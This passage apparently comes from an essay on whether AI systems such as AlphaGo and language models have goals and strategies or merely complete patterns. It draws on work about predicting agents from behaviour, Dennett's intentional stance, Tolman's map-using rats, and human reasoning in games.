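A useful description may still be wrong about the mechanism. Orseau and colleagues note that the move-selecting network of AlphaGo, a program that plays the board game Go, is entirely reactive when it runs without search, yet the simplest description of it is that it wants to win. This mismatch matters because such a description can fail, as Bellot, Richens and Everitt (2025) show in *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour*. They imagine a medical AI that chooses between two treatments. The table gives the percentage chance of a good outcome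 according to two internal models that the AI might have.

| Internal model | Ordinary patients, treatment A | Ordinary patients, treatment B | Blood pressure fixed by a drug, treatment A | Blood pressure fixed by a drug, treatment B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 40 | 60 | 20 | 80 |
| Second | 40 | 60 | 80 | 40 |

With ordinary patients, both internal models lead the AI to choose treatment B, and they agree about everything an observer could record. But once another drug fixes the patients' blood pressure, the first model still leads to B, while the second leads to A. The observer could not predict which treatment the AI would then choose from any amount of data on ordinary patients. Bellot and colleagues also prove that past behaviour can sometimes rule out a choice in a new situation.

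Dennett partly answers this by arguing that success in enough different situations does constrain what is inside a system. A simple thermostat could just as well control the water level in a tank, so its states are hardly about temperature. If engineers gave it eyes, a knowledge of geography and the job of buying fuel, its internal organisation would eventually suit almost nothing except heating that room. This is a good reason to test models in varied situations, but it does not remove the problem that Bellot and colleagues describe, because there may always be an untested situation in which two internal models that matched in every test would lead to different behaviour.

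*Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* (2025) notes that language models' beliefs change easily with context, and that the models readily take a description of a situation as an instruction to play a role. If a model is reckless when playing one leader and cautious when playing another, an observer needs to know whether to attribute the goal to the model or to the role. *AI and World Models* (2026) denies that language models have any beliefs, and blames the intentional stance for people's habit of seeing a mind in anything that can hold a conversation. That is a fair warning about casual impressions, but it does not explain why a single inferred belief predicts so many of a model's answers. Goldstein and Levinstein, in *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?*, examine both a model's internal representations and its dispositions to act, rather than relying on either alone.

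### The comparison with people

Some people think the contrast between strategy and pattern completion is false, because human strategy also rests on learned patterns. Frankish (2024), in *What are large language models doing*, asks what separates conversation from mechanically producing text, given that neural mechanisms produce human speech too. Frankish looks for the answer in whether a speaker has reasons for speaking, such as wanting to know something.

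People rely on habits and rules of thumb in games. In the two-player guessing game, choosing 0 can never lose, but the human data that Kader and Lee used for this version gave an estimate of zero reasoning steps. In the persuasion game MindGames, most of the conversations in which human persuaders won over another person would have failed with the program. Smolin and Wilder add that people's judgments change with the wording of a question and break the rules of probability. If relying on learned patterns meant that a language model had no strategy, then most people would have no strategy most of the time.

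The best reply is to accept all this and point out that people choose both by pattern completion and by causal planning, and that the two lead to different behaviour in new situations. Psychologists had a similar argument about rats. As *Business World Model* (2026) recounts, Edward Tolman argued in 1948 that an internal map explained rats' behaviour in mazes better than a chain of learned responses did. A rat that has learned only a sequence of turns is lost when somebody blocks its usual path, while one with a map can find another way. The network that Vafa and colleagues trained on the shortest taxi routes had the same problem as the rat without a map when they forced it to take detours.

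Richens and Everitt's theorem supports this reply, but it also supports the view that the contrast is false. If training on patterns produced a system that adapted well to a large enough range of changes, that system would have to contain a causal model.

Language models have had mixed results in new situations so far. The reasoning models that Kader and Lee tested did badly when the target in the guessing game was above the average, while the much newer GPT-5.4 did well at new card games against programs whose strategies it had been given. Neither test gave a model much chance to influence its opponent's later behavior, which is where planning and pattern completion should differ most.
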